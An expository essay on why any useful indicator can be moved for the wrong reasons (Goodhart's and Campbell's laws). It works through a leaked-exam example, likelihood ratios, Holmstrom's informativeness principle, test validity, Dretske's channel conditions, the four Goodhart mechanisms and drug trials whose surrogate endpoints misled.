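# Useful indicators and gaming: why anything that varies can be moved for the wrong reasons

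## The argument and its terms

An indicator is an observable quantity that people use to learn about something they cannot observe directly. Exam results are used as indicators of learning, and central banks have used the quantity of money as an indicator of future inflation. An indicator can improve while the thing it is meant to track stays the same. This weakness is usually known as Goodhart's law, after a remark about monetary policy that later writers broadened into a rule about all kinds of targets. The more general argument is that an indicator is informative only if it varies with the thing of interest, and whatever varies will usually respond to other things too.

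Suppose that half of a group of 100 students have mastered a subject. Of these 50, 90% pass the exam; of the other 50, 20% do. So 55 students pass, 45 of whom have mastered the subject. An employer who hires someone with a pass has an 82% chance of getting a person who knows the subject, against 50% for a student picked at random. Now suppose the questions leak, and the pass rate among students who haven't mastered the subject rises to 80%, while the rate among the others stays at 90%. Then 85 students pass, but only 53% of them know the subject. The pass rate has risen by 30 points although no student's knowledge has changed, and hiring someone with a pass is only slightly better than picking a student at random.

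In this example, the exam result is the *indicator*, and mastery is the *property* the employer wants to know about. Studying raises a student's chance of passing by increasing their mastery, whereas reading the leaked questions raises it without increasing mastery. An *unrelated route* is any way of changing an indicator without changing the property. A student can take one honestly and unknowingly, for example if their practice book happened to contain the exam questions. *Gaming* is deliberately using an unrelated route to get a better reading.

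*Pressure* is any process that favours high readings (or low ones, where low is good). Employers who hire only people with a pass exert pressure, and so does natural selection, though without intent. The leak made gaming possible but was not pressure; the prospect of a job gave students a reason to do it. *Decoupling* is the partial or complete loss of the indicator's dependence on the property. The gap between the two pass rates fell from 70 points before the leak to 10 afterwards, so the exam has largely but not completely decoupled.

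Other writers use slightly different terms. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of how people evaluate research software, follows standard measurement terminology in calling the property a "construct", and uses "metric" for the repeatable computation that yields an indicator's value. The number of stars that users give a project on the code-hosting site GitHub is a metric, but counting stars carefully doesn't establish whether they indicate scientific impact. Mathematical papers tend to use the terms "proxy" and "goal". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ (the Greek letter xi) the discrepancy between them. For the exam, M is the mark, G is mastery, and ξ is everything else that affects the mark, such as luck, a good night's sleep or a leaked question paper. An unrelated route changes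 ξ while G stays fixed.

### The four steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. An indicator is useful only if its value depends on the property.
2. Whatever can take different values has causes, and some of those causes can change without any change in the property.
3. So no useful indicator is proof against moving for other reasons.
4. So the question to ask of an indicator is under which pressure, and over what time, it holds.

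Step 3 follows from the first two. If an indicator's value depends on the property, it must be able to vary, and step 2 applies to anything that can vary. The argument therefore depends mostly on step 2, which is an empirical claim rather than a logical truth. We can imagine an indicator whose every cause runs through the property, and step 3 would fail for that indicator. Step 4 is more a change of question than a deduction. If every useful indicator can move for the wrong reasons, sorting indicators into safe and unsafe would label them all unsafe, so anyone choosing between them needs to know how much pressure each can withstand and for how long.

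The steps of the argument come from several literatures. The first is widely accepted in statistics and measurement theory. Economists and evaluation researchers have supplied most of the famous cases of the second, and mathematicians have more recently worked out versions of it for proxies under selection. No single author is responsible for the whole argument, and those named most often were making narrower points.

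### Campbell, Goodhart and Strathern

The American psychologist Donald Campbell presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Hungary in 1974. The paper is about how to find out whether social programmes work. Campbell wrote that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ..." and the more apt to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. He counted these as two laws, called them pessimistic, and admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

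Campbell's clearest case was achievement tests. In Texarkana, a programme for children who had fallen behind paid outside contractors according to the pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to particular questions on the final paper. Campbell thought such tests could be valuable indicators "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence", but that once the score becomes the goal of the teaching, it loses that value and the teaching suffers as well. The leaked exam example involves only the first kind of damage, because mastery doesn't change. Campbell found a nastier instance in police work. Where superiors judged departments by the share of crimes they solved, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including, one observer believed, some he had not committed.

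Goodhart's law arose at about the same time, in monetary policy. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and credit. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, called the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984, a reprint of his 1975 paper). The Bank's economists had been estimating equations for how much money people and firms would want to hold. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, Hacche recalled that an earlier Bank paper had found these equations accurate enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy", but he had to re-examine them in light of newer experience.

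According to a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), central banks began to set targets for money growth in the early 1970s to control inflation. Each tended to pick the definition of money that had had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, which led Goodhart to remark at a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

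Goodhart meant the remark half as a joke. According to the same account, it rested only on "some limited empirical observation", and Radix UK's *Big data* quotes him calling it "a throwaway line in a speech". But the observation was better than these descriptions suggest. An oil shock and a property boom and bust had just shaken the economy, and would have damaged relationships of this kind whatever the central banks did, but Goodhart noticed that the chosen targets seemed to fare worst. Luck could explain part of this, since a definition of money chosen for its excellent past fit probably owed some of that fit to chance. But once the luck ran out, that definition should have performed about as well as the others, not worse. McIntyre (2000), quoting a popular encyclopaedia, gives a likelier explanation, which is that financial institutions can easily invent new types of financial asset. If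 the authorities restrict one kind of deposit, a bank can offer an equivalent under another name, so the official count of money can change even if people's spending does not.

The best-known version came two decades later, from other writers. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, gave Goodhart's law as the rule "that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern reworded this in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities, as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* notes that she, like Campbell, had examinations in mind. She complained that the more everybody expects a 2.1 (the second-best class of British degree), the less useful the grade is for telling students apart. This problem differs slightly from that of the leaked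 exam, because the grade would stop separating students even if they all reached a 2.1 honestly, by learning more.

Campbell, Goodhart and Strathern were all writing about numbers used for control. Campbell's law applies when people use an indicator to make decisions, Goodhart's when someone puts pressure on a regularity "for control purposes", and Strathern's when a measure has become a target. Step 2 has no such condition, so it covers more cases than any of the three laws. For example, if exam questions leak in a year when the results have no consequences, marks will still go up among students who happen to see them. Step 2 is also weaker, because it is only the claim that a route exists, whereas Campbell and Goodhart held that using an indicator tends to lead people to take such routes. Their cases are therefore good evidence for step 2, but step 2 alone does not imply their laws.

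This difference is easy to miss because people use the name "Goodhart's law" for several things. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, remark that the law has been interpreted so broadly that its meaning may now be ambiguous. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which draws on their work, lists at least four separate mechanisms under that name.

Some people want to narrow Goodhart's law again. In *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, the writer Dan Davies argues that Strathern's version "can't be right" and that the law applies only to indirect measures. Goodhart can hardly have been against targets, he argues, because he advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, the beginning of modern inflation targeting. Davies also argues that the number of smallpox cases doesn't become a bad measure of smallpox when a vaccination programme aims to reduce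 it. In his view, someone who measures the output they actually care about may measure it badly, but nobody can game the measure.

One of Davies's readers replied that officials count only detected or reported smallpox cases, and can lower either figure by testing less or by threatening people who report any. The reply seems right. The Texarkana contractors defended themselves by pointing out that the agreed goal was a higher score on that particular test. If one accepts this, the indicator and the property are the same thing, and teaching the answers was good work. So there is an exemption from step 2, but whoever claims it has to stop caring about anything beyond the score, and the people who paid for the teaching plainly did care. Davies is still right, against Strathern, that making a measure a target does not by itself spoil it.

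### Can move, will move, worthless

People who invoke these laws often conflate three claims: that an indicator can move without the property changing, that it will, and that it is worthless once it has. Only the first follows from the four steps.

*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes an index for measuring that first claim. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model, and a participant may be able to raise its own score without benefiting the group. For each change of behaviour open to a participant, the index divides the gain in the metric by the gain in welfare plus a small constant, which keeps the denominator above zero. It then takes the largest ratio that any participant can achieve. If we replace welfare with mastery, a student who reads the leaked questions gains marks but no mastery, so the ratio is very large. According to the paper,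 a large value shows that the metric can rise without a matching gain in welfare, but does not by itself guarantee harmful gaming.

Whether the indicator will move depends on the pressure to move it, as Campbell illustrated with a comparison from Chicago. Voting there was protected by elaborate precautions, while the census had only a few, which anyone could have evaded easily. Yet people in the region distrusted the voting figures and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on votes, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census. The census was still inaccurate, since it missed many young black men, but that error didn't require gaming. This is one man's impression of one city, but it is enough to show that an indicator can be easy to game without being gamed.

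Campbell and Goodhart both described the effect as a matter of degree. Campbell's sentence has the form "the more, the more", and Goodhart wrote only that regularities "tend to" collapse. ASCD's *Better Tests Don't Guarantee Better Instruction* also makes it a matter of degree, summarizing Campbell's law as higher stakes, less validity. It adds that gains on American states' high-stakes tests do not seem to carry over to lower-stakes ones. In Strathern's version, a measure ceases to be good when it becomes a target, with no mention of degree, so a reader could reasonably think that this happens at once and every time.

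It also suggests that nothing of value is left afterwards. This third claim is the least secure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) examines what happens to a proxy as selection on it becomes more severe, by keeping only the cases whose reading lies above a threshold and then raising the threshold. Sometimes the proxy stays informative as the threshold rises, and the goal climbs to its maximum. Sometimes the correlation between the two disappears, and at worst the goal sinks to its minimum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* traces the difference largely to ξ, in particular to how often very large discrepancies occur compared with very high values of the goal.

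The leaked exam still has some use. It is almost useless to the employer, since a pass now raises the chance of mastery only from 50% to 53%. It is more useful to a tutor who wants to know which students need help. Of the 15 students who still fail, 10 have not mastered the subject. Before the leak, 40 of the 45 who failed had not mastered it, so a fail is now weaker evidence, but still worth the tutor's attention. The tutor's larger problem is the 40 students who need help just as much but now pass.

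## Why a useful indicator has to vary

Step 1 is the claim that an indicator is useful only if its value depends on the property. Few people would dispute this, but it is easy to confuse with the false claim that a useful indicator must have been seen to vary. To separate the two claims, we need a way to measure dependence.

### How much a reading is worth

The *likelihood ratio* of a reading is how much more probable that reading is when the property is present than when it is absent. Before the exam questions leaked, the pass rates were 90% with mastery and 20% without, so the likelihood ratio of a pass was 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. An employer multiplies this ratio by the odds of mastery before seeing the result. Half the students had mastered the subject, so those odds were 1 to 1, and a pass raises them to 4.5 to 1, a probability of 4.5/5.5, or 82%. After the leak, the pass rate without mastery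 is 80%, so the ratio falls to 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 and the probability of mastery given a pass falls to 53%.

The ratio for a fail is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 before the leak and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 after it. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds that the property is present, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged.

*Mutual information* is the amount by which learning the reading reduces uncertainty about the property, averaged over all possible readings. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. If the property has probability p, the uncertainty is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This equals 1 when p is one half, and 0 when p is 0 or 1.

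An employer who picks one of the students at random starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about whether that student has mastered the subject. Before the leak, 55% of students pass and 45% fail. The employer is left with 0.68 bits of uncertainty about a student who passed and 0.50 bits about one who failed. The weighted average is 0.60, so the exam result provides about 0.40 bits of information. After the leak, the average remaining uncertainty is 0.99 bits, so the result provides about 0.01.

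Mutual information also depends on how common the property is, so it can change while the likelihood ratio stays the same. If only one student in ten had mastered the subject, the likelihood ratio of a pass before the leak would still be 4.5, but the exam would provide only 0.14 bits of information. The employer would have less to learn from it, because guessing "no" for every student would already be right about nine students in ten.

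Suppose the examiners pass every student, whatever they write. The probability of a pass is 1 with or without mastery, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result provides zero bits of information about mastery. Employers can't learn anything from it, and students can't game the exam because they already get the best possible result.

Variation alone would not make it useful. If the examiners tossed a coin for each student, the results would vary but the ratio would still be 1. *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske's Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a blog post about a philosopher's theory of knowledge, uses the example of a stopped clock. A day has 1,440 minutes, so if the clock shows 6:30 pm, the probability that it is 6:30 pm is still 1 in 1,440. Even a worthless indicator can be tampered with, though, since anyone can turn the hands of a stopped clock or swap the coin for a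 weighted one.

### When a signal belongs in a contract

Economists arrived at the same requirement while studying pay. An employer often cannot see how hard someone works, only the outcome, which also depends on luck. A flat wage gives the worker no reason to make an effort, while pay that depends on the outcome exposes the worker to bad luck. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when both sides would be better off if pay also depended on another signal, such as a supervisor's report. He concluded that "a signal is valuable if and only if it is informative".

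Holmstrom gave "informative" an exact meaning. Write *a* for effort, *x* for the outcome and *y* for the signal. The signal is uninformative if the joint probability of *x* and *y* splits into two factors:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a)

Effort appears only in the second factor and the signal only in the first, so once the employer knows the outcome, the signal gives them no reason to change their estimate of effort. As Holmstrom put it, "pure randomization does not pay", and basing the worker's wage on such a signal would add only randomness to it.

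Holmstrom also showed, more surprisingly, that any informative signal improves the contract, however noisy it is, provided that it costs nothing to collect and use. The employer can let pay depend only slightly on a very noisy signal. If the stakes are small enough, the extra risk hardly matters even to a cautious worker, while the incentive still improves. Holmstrom didn't claim that the improvement would be large, and he warned that an employer who will consider only certain simple kinds of contract may find no use for an informative signal.

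As Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb state the principle, a signal has positive value if and only if it affects the likelihood ratio. Here the ratio compares the probability of what the employer sees under slightly different levels of effort, rather than with and without mastery. According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, economists have tested whether chief executives' pay is efficient by looking for informative signals that their contracts leave out. But the original proof is less general than the principle's high reputation suggests. It assumes that one level of effort is uniquely best for the worker under the chosen contract, and Holmstrom admitted that this is very difficult to check except in specific problems.

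One of his examples shows that step 1 needs a qualification. If a natural disaster destroys a crop, he argued, the landowner should not hold the farm workers responsible for the harvest. News of the disaster is therefore worth having, even though its likelihood ratio, taken alone, is 1 because the workers' effort has no effect on whether disasters happen.

Suppose that floods come in one year in five and ruin every harvest. In other years the harvest fails for 20% of diligent workers and 60% of idle ones. If a landowner knows only that the harvest failed, this was 1.9 times as probable with idle workers as with diligent ones (68% against 36%). If the landowner also knows that there was no flood, the ratio rises to 3. If there was a flood, the ratio is 1, so the failed harvest is no evidence of idleness. An indicator that is unrelated to the property on its own, as flooding is to idleness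 here, can therefore still be useful if it changes what people should conclude from something else they know.

The principle supports step 1 but doesn't prevent gaming. The worker in Holmstrom's model chooses only how hard to work. Luck can affect the signal, but the worker can't fake it, so the model doesn't show whether a signal would stay informative if workers could fake it.

### What makes a test valid

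Psychologists have debated for decades what it means for a test to measure what it is supposed to measure. In *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the results. A mercury thermometer meets this definition because a rise in temperature makes the mercury expand.

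This condition is stricter than step 1 in one respect, because it requires the property to affect the indicator. A barometer usually falls before a storm, so a fall is evidence that a storm is coming. But the storm doesn't cause the fall, since low air pressure causes both. On the causal account, the barometer is a valid measure of air pressure but not of storms, though a sailor can still use it to predict them. Step 1 is about what people can learn from an indicator, so it has to include indicators that share a cause with the property as well as those that the property affects.

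Larroulet Philippi (2021) points out in *Valid for What?* that the causal condition is also ambiguous. On a strict reading, all variations in the attribute, and nothing else, must produce variations in the results. No intelligence test could meet this standard. A test has a limited number of questions, so it misses small differences, and motivation, concentration and mood also affect the score. The words "nothing else" would also rule out every unrelated route, so if an indicator had to meet this standard to be useful, step 2 would imply that there are no useful indicators.

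On a lenient reading, a test is valid if some variations in the attribute cause some of the variation in the results. Larroulet Philippi thinks this would make far too many tests valid. Intelligence probably has some effect on income, and income affects how much people travel for pleasure, so a survey of holiday travel would count as a valid intelligence test. Borsboom and colleagues could reply that the survey is a valid but very poor test, because they separate whether a test measures something from how well it does so.

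Larroulet Philippi concludes that no fixed standard between these extremes would work either, because how good a test must be depends on what people want it for. The Hamilton Depression Rating Scale has 17 questions, some of them about sleep. It may be good enough to show whether depression is more common in one region than another. In a trial of a new antidepressant it could mislead badly, because a drug that merely helped patients sleep would improve their scores.

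The lenient reading of step 1 is correct because the step sets only a minimum requirement. An indicator can meet it and still be almost useless, like the leaked exam. A higher standard would have to be set for a particular purpose, and the tutor and the employer use the same exam for different purposes.

### Indicators that never seem to vary

A working smoke alarm that has hung in a hallway for ten years without sounding is consistent with step 1, because its reading would have changed in a fire. That is why the family is right to rely on it. A second alarm whose battery died on the day it went up would have an identical record, but it would have stayed silent in a fire.

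Suppose the working alarm would stay silent in 5% of fires and almost always stays silent when there is no fire. Its silence then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.05, so it cuts the odds of a fire by a factor of 20. The dead alarm is silent either way, so its ratio is 1 and its silence leaves the odds unchanged. To tell the two alarms apart, someone has to hold a source of smoke under each one or find out how other alarms of the same model have behaved in real fires, because studying the ten-year record more closely would not help.

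The alarm also shows why mutual information is a poor guide to an indicator's worth. If there is a fire on one night in 10,000, even a perfect alarm carries only about 0.0015 bits a night, roughly a tenth of what the leaked exam carries. The family could assume there was no fire and be right on almost every night, but they keep the alarm because missing a real fire could do them so much harm.

A test on which everyone now scores full marks is harder to judge, because the marks alone don't show why. The students may all have learned the material. The test then gives no information about which of them have mastered it, but only because they all have, and a student who hadn't would still lose marks. Or the questions may have leaked, or be so easy that anyone could answer them. A teacher can check by giving the same test to people who have never studied the subject. If they also score full marks,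 the test can't show whether anyone has learned the material.

A test that passes this check may still be useless for answering a different question. Once candidates get full marks, the test cannot show which of them are more able. A body that licenses electricians may not care, since it only wants to know whether each candidate is competent. But a university with ten places and a hundred perfect scores cannot use the test to choose among those applicants, which is the problem Strathern saw in the 2.1.

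Some indicators can rule a property out but can't confirm it. Suppose every student who has mastered the subject passes a basic-skills check, and so do 90% of those who haven't. A fail has a likelihood ratio of 0, so it shows that the student hasn't mastered the subject. A pass has a ratio of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and raises the probability of mastery from 50% to just under 53%. The check provides about 0.05 bits of information, more than three times as much as the leaked exam, and nearly all of it comes from the one student in twenty who fails. An employer who looked only at passes would therefore think the check slightly worse than the exam. A pass is still evidence of mastery, though very weak, because if a fail lowers the probability, a pass must raise it at least a little.

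### Dependence without observed variation

Records can also make an indicator seem useful after it has stopped being so. An employer who had studied only the exam results from before the leak might keep trusting the exam after it. So an indicator can be useful without having varied in the past, and past variation doesn't show that it is still useful. Step 1 requires *counterfactual dependence*, which means that the reading would have been different if the property had been different.

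Philosophers have argued about whether information can be defined in terms of counterfactuals. Cohen and Meskin proposed a theory in 2006 that uses them instead of probabilities. *Shell games, information, and counterfactuals* (2008) objects that the theory misses genuine cases of information being passed on, and *Counterfactuals vs. conditional probabilities* (2008) argues that none of the three advantages they claimed for it is real.

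The exam shows how a strict counterfactual test can go wrong. A student who mastered the subject and passed might also have passed without mastering it, since even before the leak one in five students who hadn't mastered it passed. The pass was still good evidence of mastery, because without mastery the student's chance of passing would have been 20% instead of 90%. We can avoid the problem by applying the counterfactual to the probability of the reading instead of the reading itself.

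Step 1 should therefore read: *an indicator is useful only if, given what its user already knows, its readings would have different probabilities in the cases the user needs to tell apart.* An indicator that meets this condition must be able to move, even if it never has, and step 2 applies to anything that can move.

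## How an indicator moves while the property stays the same

To make step 2 more exact, write the reading as

I = f(P, Z)

where I is the indicator, P is the property, and Z, like the ξ in M = G + ξ, stands for everything else that affects the reading. An unrelated route exists when some part of Z can change while P stays fixed, and the reading (or the probability of each reading) changes as a result.

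The earlier equation is the special case in which the effects of the property and everything else add up. The general form is more useful here because it allows the same change in Z to have a large effect at one level of P and none at another. The leak, for instance, made no difference to the pass rate among students who had mastered the subject. Suppose instead that an easier exam had added 10 points to both original rates, 90% and 20%. More students would have passed without learning anything, but a pass would still have had a likelihood ratio of 3.3 (100% against 30%). The leak made a pass much weaker evidence of mastery because it helped only the students who had not mastered the subject.

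The property need not affect the reading at all. When a sailor uses a barometer to predict a storm, air pressure and other factors move the needle, not the future storm. Air pressure decreases with altitude, so carrying the barometer up a hill makes the reading fall even when no storm is coming.

Some indicators may depend on almost nothing in Z, but most are more like the exam, in that several different factors can move them while the property stays the same.

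An indicator can move while the property stays the same, often because something else affects the reading, such as the height of the hill or a student's nerves. The instrument or the record can also be at fault. A kitchen scale with a worn spring gives the wrong weight, and a clerk who types 72 instead of 27 gives a student a better mark for the same exam performance.

An average or a rate can also change because different people are measured. Before the leak, 55 of the 100 students passed. Suppose the school persuades 25 of the 50 students who haven't mastered the subject to stay at home, and these 25 are no weaker than the other 25. Of the 75 who sit the exam, 50 pass, so the pass rate rises from 55% to 67%, though no student has learned anything or become more likely to pass. This misleads a parent who uses the pass rate to compare schools, but not an employer who looks at one student's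 result, because the likelihood ratio of a pass is still 4.5. So whether a change in Z is an unrelated route depends on which property someone wants to learn about.

### What people take as fixed

People who read a thermometer assume that the glass isn't cracked and that nobody is holding a match under the bulb. Such assumptions are central to the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of information.

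According to Dretske's *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), a signal carries the information that something is so only if the signal makes it certain. The probability that it is so must be 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, and less than 1 given that knowledge alone. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if its reading rules out an empty tank.

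One of Dretske's reasons for demanding certainty was that information should survive perfect copying. If A is 91% probable given B, and B is 91% probable given C, then A may be only about 83% probable given C. With a threshold of 90%, B would carry the information that A, and C would carry the information that B, but C would not carry the information that A.

By this standard, the exam never carried the information that a student had mastered the subject, because even before the leak a pass made mastery only 82% probable. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought Dretske was wrong to require a probability of 1, but didn't think the mistake was fatal to Dretske's general plan. The likelihood ratio avoids this requirement because it measures how far a reading shifts the odds. But it still depends on another of Dretske's ideas, which he used to defend the requirement against sceptics.

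A sceptic can point out that no instrument makes anything certain. A voltmeter's spring could weaken, the resistance of its wires could change, or a prankster could interfere with it. Dretske replied that people treat such things as fixed when they calculate how much information a signal carries. He called these *channel conditions*. If every logical possibility counted, he argued, no signal would ever carry information, just as no refrigerator would ever be empty if air molecules counted as contents. He accepted that the choice of what to treat as fixed has "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element".

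The exam's likelihood ratio also depends on channel conditions. The 20% pass rate among students who hadn't mastered the subject averages over parts of Z that vary from student to student, such as luck and sleep. Other parts, including the secrecy of the questions, were the same for all of them. So 4.5 is the likelihood ratio of a pass when the questions are secret. An employer can't tell from these results what the ratio would be if the questions weren't secret.

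Pressure can change the channel conditions themselves. Dretske was answering sceptics, and in his summary he doesn't consider what happens when someone stands to gain from breaking a channel condition. Students in a school laboratory can reasonably ignore the possibility that someone has tampered with the voltmeter, because nobody would gain much by it. But a household saves money when its electricity meter reads low, so the supplier would be wrong to ignore tampering, even if the meter were better made than the voltmeter. What people can safely treat as fixed therefore depends partly on what they use the reading for.

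A mere suspicion of tampering has very different effects under the two accounts. Dretske held that you can't know Jimmy is home by seeing him come through the door if it might be his twin brother Johnny, even if Johnny rarely comes home at that hour. Seeing him doesn't give you the information as long as Johnny remains a relevant possibility. The likelihood ratio, by contrast, falls gradually as the suspicion grows. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 10% chance that the questions leaked. The pass rate without mastery is then 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%, so the ratio falls from 4.5 to about 3.5, and a pass makes mastery 78% probable instead of 82%. The employer should trust the exam a little less but has no reason to discard it.

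### Four mechanisms, only one of which needs an opponent

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms by which a metric can diverge from a goal under optimization pressure. They use "regulator" to mean any person or body that makes decisions using a metric. In the simplest case, the regulator keeps only the options that score above some threshold.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when selecting by a proxy selects for noise as well as the goal. *Embedded Agency* uses the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidates are usually less exceptional in skill than in height. The coach therefore picks some players whose height overstates their skill, even though nobody's height has changed. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, no inexact metric can avoid this effect. *Embedded Agency* describes it as the easiest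 of the four types to beat, because a coach who knows how weakly height predicts skill can allow for it. Both claims can be true, because allowing for the effect makes the coach's expectations more accurate without making the players any better.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection leads to cases unlike those in which people first observed the relationship. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so a table that predicts storm damage from its readings could be accurate in ordinary weather and badly wrong in a hurricane. A similar error can arise with an accurate gauge if someone fits a straight line to a relationship that curves outside the range of the data.

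*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the regulator's own action changes the relationship. A company might use wind speed measurements to choose a site for windmills, then build so many that they slow the wind. This could happen even if the company predicted the effect exactly. Manheim and Garrabrant also count a teacher who raises students' marks by altering the record, provided the teacher is the regulator.

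*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with a story about colonial India, which they treat as only supposedly historical. The British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, hoping that the number of dead cobras would show how many fewer live ones there were. They overlooked the possibility that people would breed cobras to kill for the reward, and some did.

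Regressional and extremal Goodhart require only selection, which can happen without intention, as in natural selection. Causal Goodhart requires an intervention, which Manheim and Garrabrant attribute to the regulator, but the regulator need not be trying to deceive anyone. Only adversarial Goodhart requires an opponent, and the opponent still works through one of the other three mechanisms. The cobra breeders, for example, intervened on a cause of the reading. The adversarial category is therefore defined more by who is responsible for the failure than by how it happens. Preventing gaming would eliminate adversarial Goodhart but leave the other three.

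### Drugs that improve the reading

Medicine provides the clearest cases of an indicator failing even when nobody has gamed it. Researchers who test a drug usually want to know whether it helps patients live longer or feel better, but finding out can take years and thousands of patients. They often measure something quicker instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size, which is called a *surrogate endpoint*. The outcome that matters to patients is the *true endpoint*. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, describe the cost of measuring the true endpoint as a powerful incentive to look for trial designs that need fewer patients and less time.

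Irregular heartbeats failed badly as a surrogate in the testing of two heart drugs, encainide and flecainide. According to Healthy Skepticism, a group that examines how companies promote medicines, doctors used the drugs partly because they reduced the irregular beats recorded on patients' electrocardiograms. A randomised trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), then compared the drugs with a placebo. Patients who took the drugs were more than twice as likely to die as those who took the placebo.

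The drugs did suppress the irregular beats. Nobody had tampered with the electrocardiograms, and the doctors didn't mean to deceive anyone. But they mistakenly took fewer irregular beats as a sign of a lower risk of death in patients taking these drugs. Healthy Skepticism argues that people often confuse a surrogate with the disease itself, when the surrogate is a risk factor for the disease.

The statistician Ross Prentice had tried to work out what a surrogate would need in order to be safe. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed that a test for whether treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for whether they differ in their effect on the true endpoint. To make this usable, he wrote the rate at which patients reach the true endpoint as λ, the time since they joined the trial as t, the treatment as x, and the history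 of the surrogate up to that time as S. His main condition is

λ(t; S, x) = λ(t; S)

If the true endpoint is death, this means once we know a patient's surrogate measurements, we learn nothing more about their risk of dying from knowing which treatment they received. The Encyclopedia of Cancer's *Prentice Criteria* explains it as a requirement that the treatment affect the true endpoint only through the surrogate. Prentice also required the surrogate to predict the true endpoint, since a coin toss would otherwise meet the main condition whenever the treatments had no effect on deaths.

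Suppose a treatment leaves the surrogate unchanged. If the condition holds, the risk of death at each level of the surrogate is also unchanged, so the overall death rate is too. Any effect on deaths must therefore show up in the surrogate. A change in the surrogate implies a change in deaths only with an extra assumption, because a treatment could change the surrogate in two ways whose effects on deaths exactly cancel out. Prentice thought researchers could usually rule this out, but said they would have to justify doing so.

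An invented example shows what happens when the condition fails. Suppose 20% of patients on a placebo have a steady heart rhythm, and a drug raises this to 80%. Each year, 4% of untreated patients with a steady rhythm die, compared with 10% of those with an unsteady one. The third row of the table adds a side effect that kills a further 8% of patients whatever their rhythm.

| | Steady rhythm | Deaths, steady | Deaths, unsteady | Deaths overall |
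|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 20% | 4% | 10% | 8.8% |
| Drug, no side effect | 80% | 4% | 10% | 5.2% |
| Drug, lethal side effect | 80% | 12% | 18% | 13.2% |

The surrogate improves by the same 60 points with or without the side effect, but the drug cuts deaths by about two fifths without it and raises them by half with it. Even with the side effect, patients with a steady rhythm die less often than other patients on the same treatment, so a researcher who looked only at patients taking the drug would find that the surrogate still predicted death and might conclude that it was working properly. Better data on untreated patients wouldn't help the researcher find the problem either, because the drug causes deaths in a way that doesn't occur in people who haven't taken it.

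Prentice concluded that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. A measure of blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. A record of how much people smoke could help to compare educational programmes for preventing lung cancer, but not drugs intended to prevent it. This is the medical version of step 4, because each treatment puts a different kind of pressure on the surrogate.

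Prentice's condition can be hard to meet even when researchers choose the surrogate carefully. He discussed using diagnoses of advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for deaths in trials of screening. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women whose cancers fall outside it have very little risk of dying. It must also be narrow enough that, among women whose cancers fall within it, screened and unscreened women die at the same rate. Broadening the definition helps with the first requirement but makes the second harder to meet. Researchers can test whether a definition works only by using data on deaths, and the surrogate was supposed to let them avoid waiting for those data.

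The National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) reproduces a set of diagrams that Thomas Fleming and David DeMets drew in 1996 to show how surrogates fail. In one, the disease affects the surrogate, but the surrogate does not contribute to the patient's harm. A treatment can then improve the surrogate without helping the patient, much as a cream might clear a rash without curing the infection behind it. In another, the disease causes harm through several pathways and the drug blocks only the one that runs through the surrogate, so the surrogate makes the drug look better than it is.

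A surrogate can also miss a real benefit if the drug works by a pathway that doesn't involve it. The property then changes while the indicator doesn't, so the dependence required by step 1 has failed, and no unrelated route is involved. In the remaining diagram, the drug has effects that are independent of the disease, like the lethal side effect in the example. The result of CAST suggests this last kind of failure. The drugs presumably did some harm of their own, because merely suppressing a harmless symptom, or blocking one of several harmful pathways, would not have made patients more likely to die.

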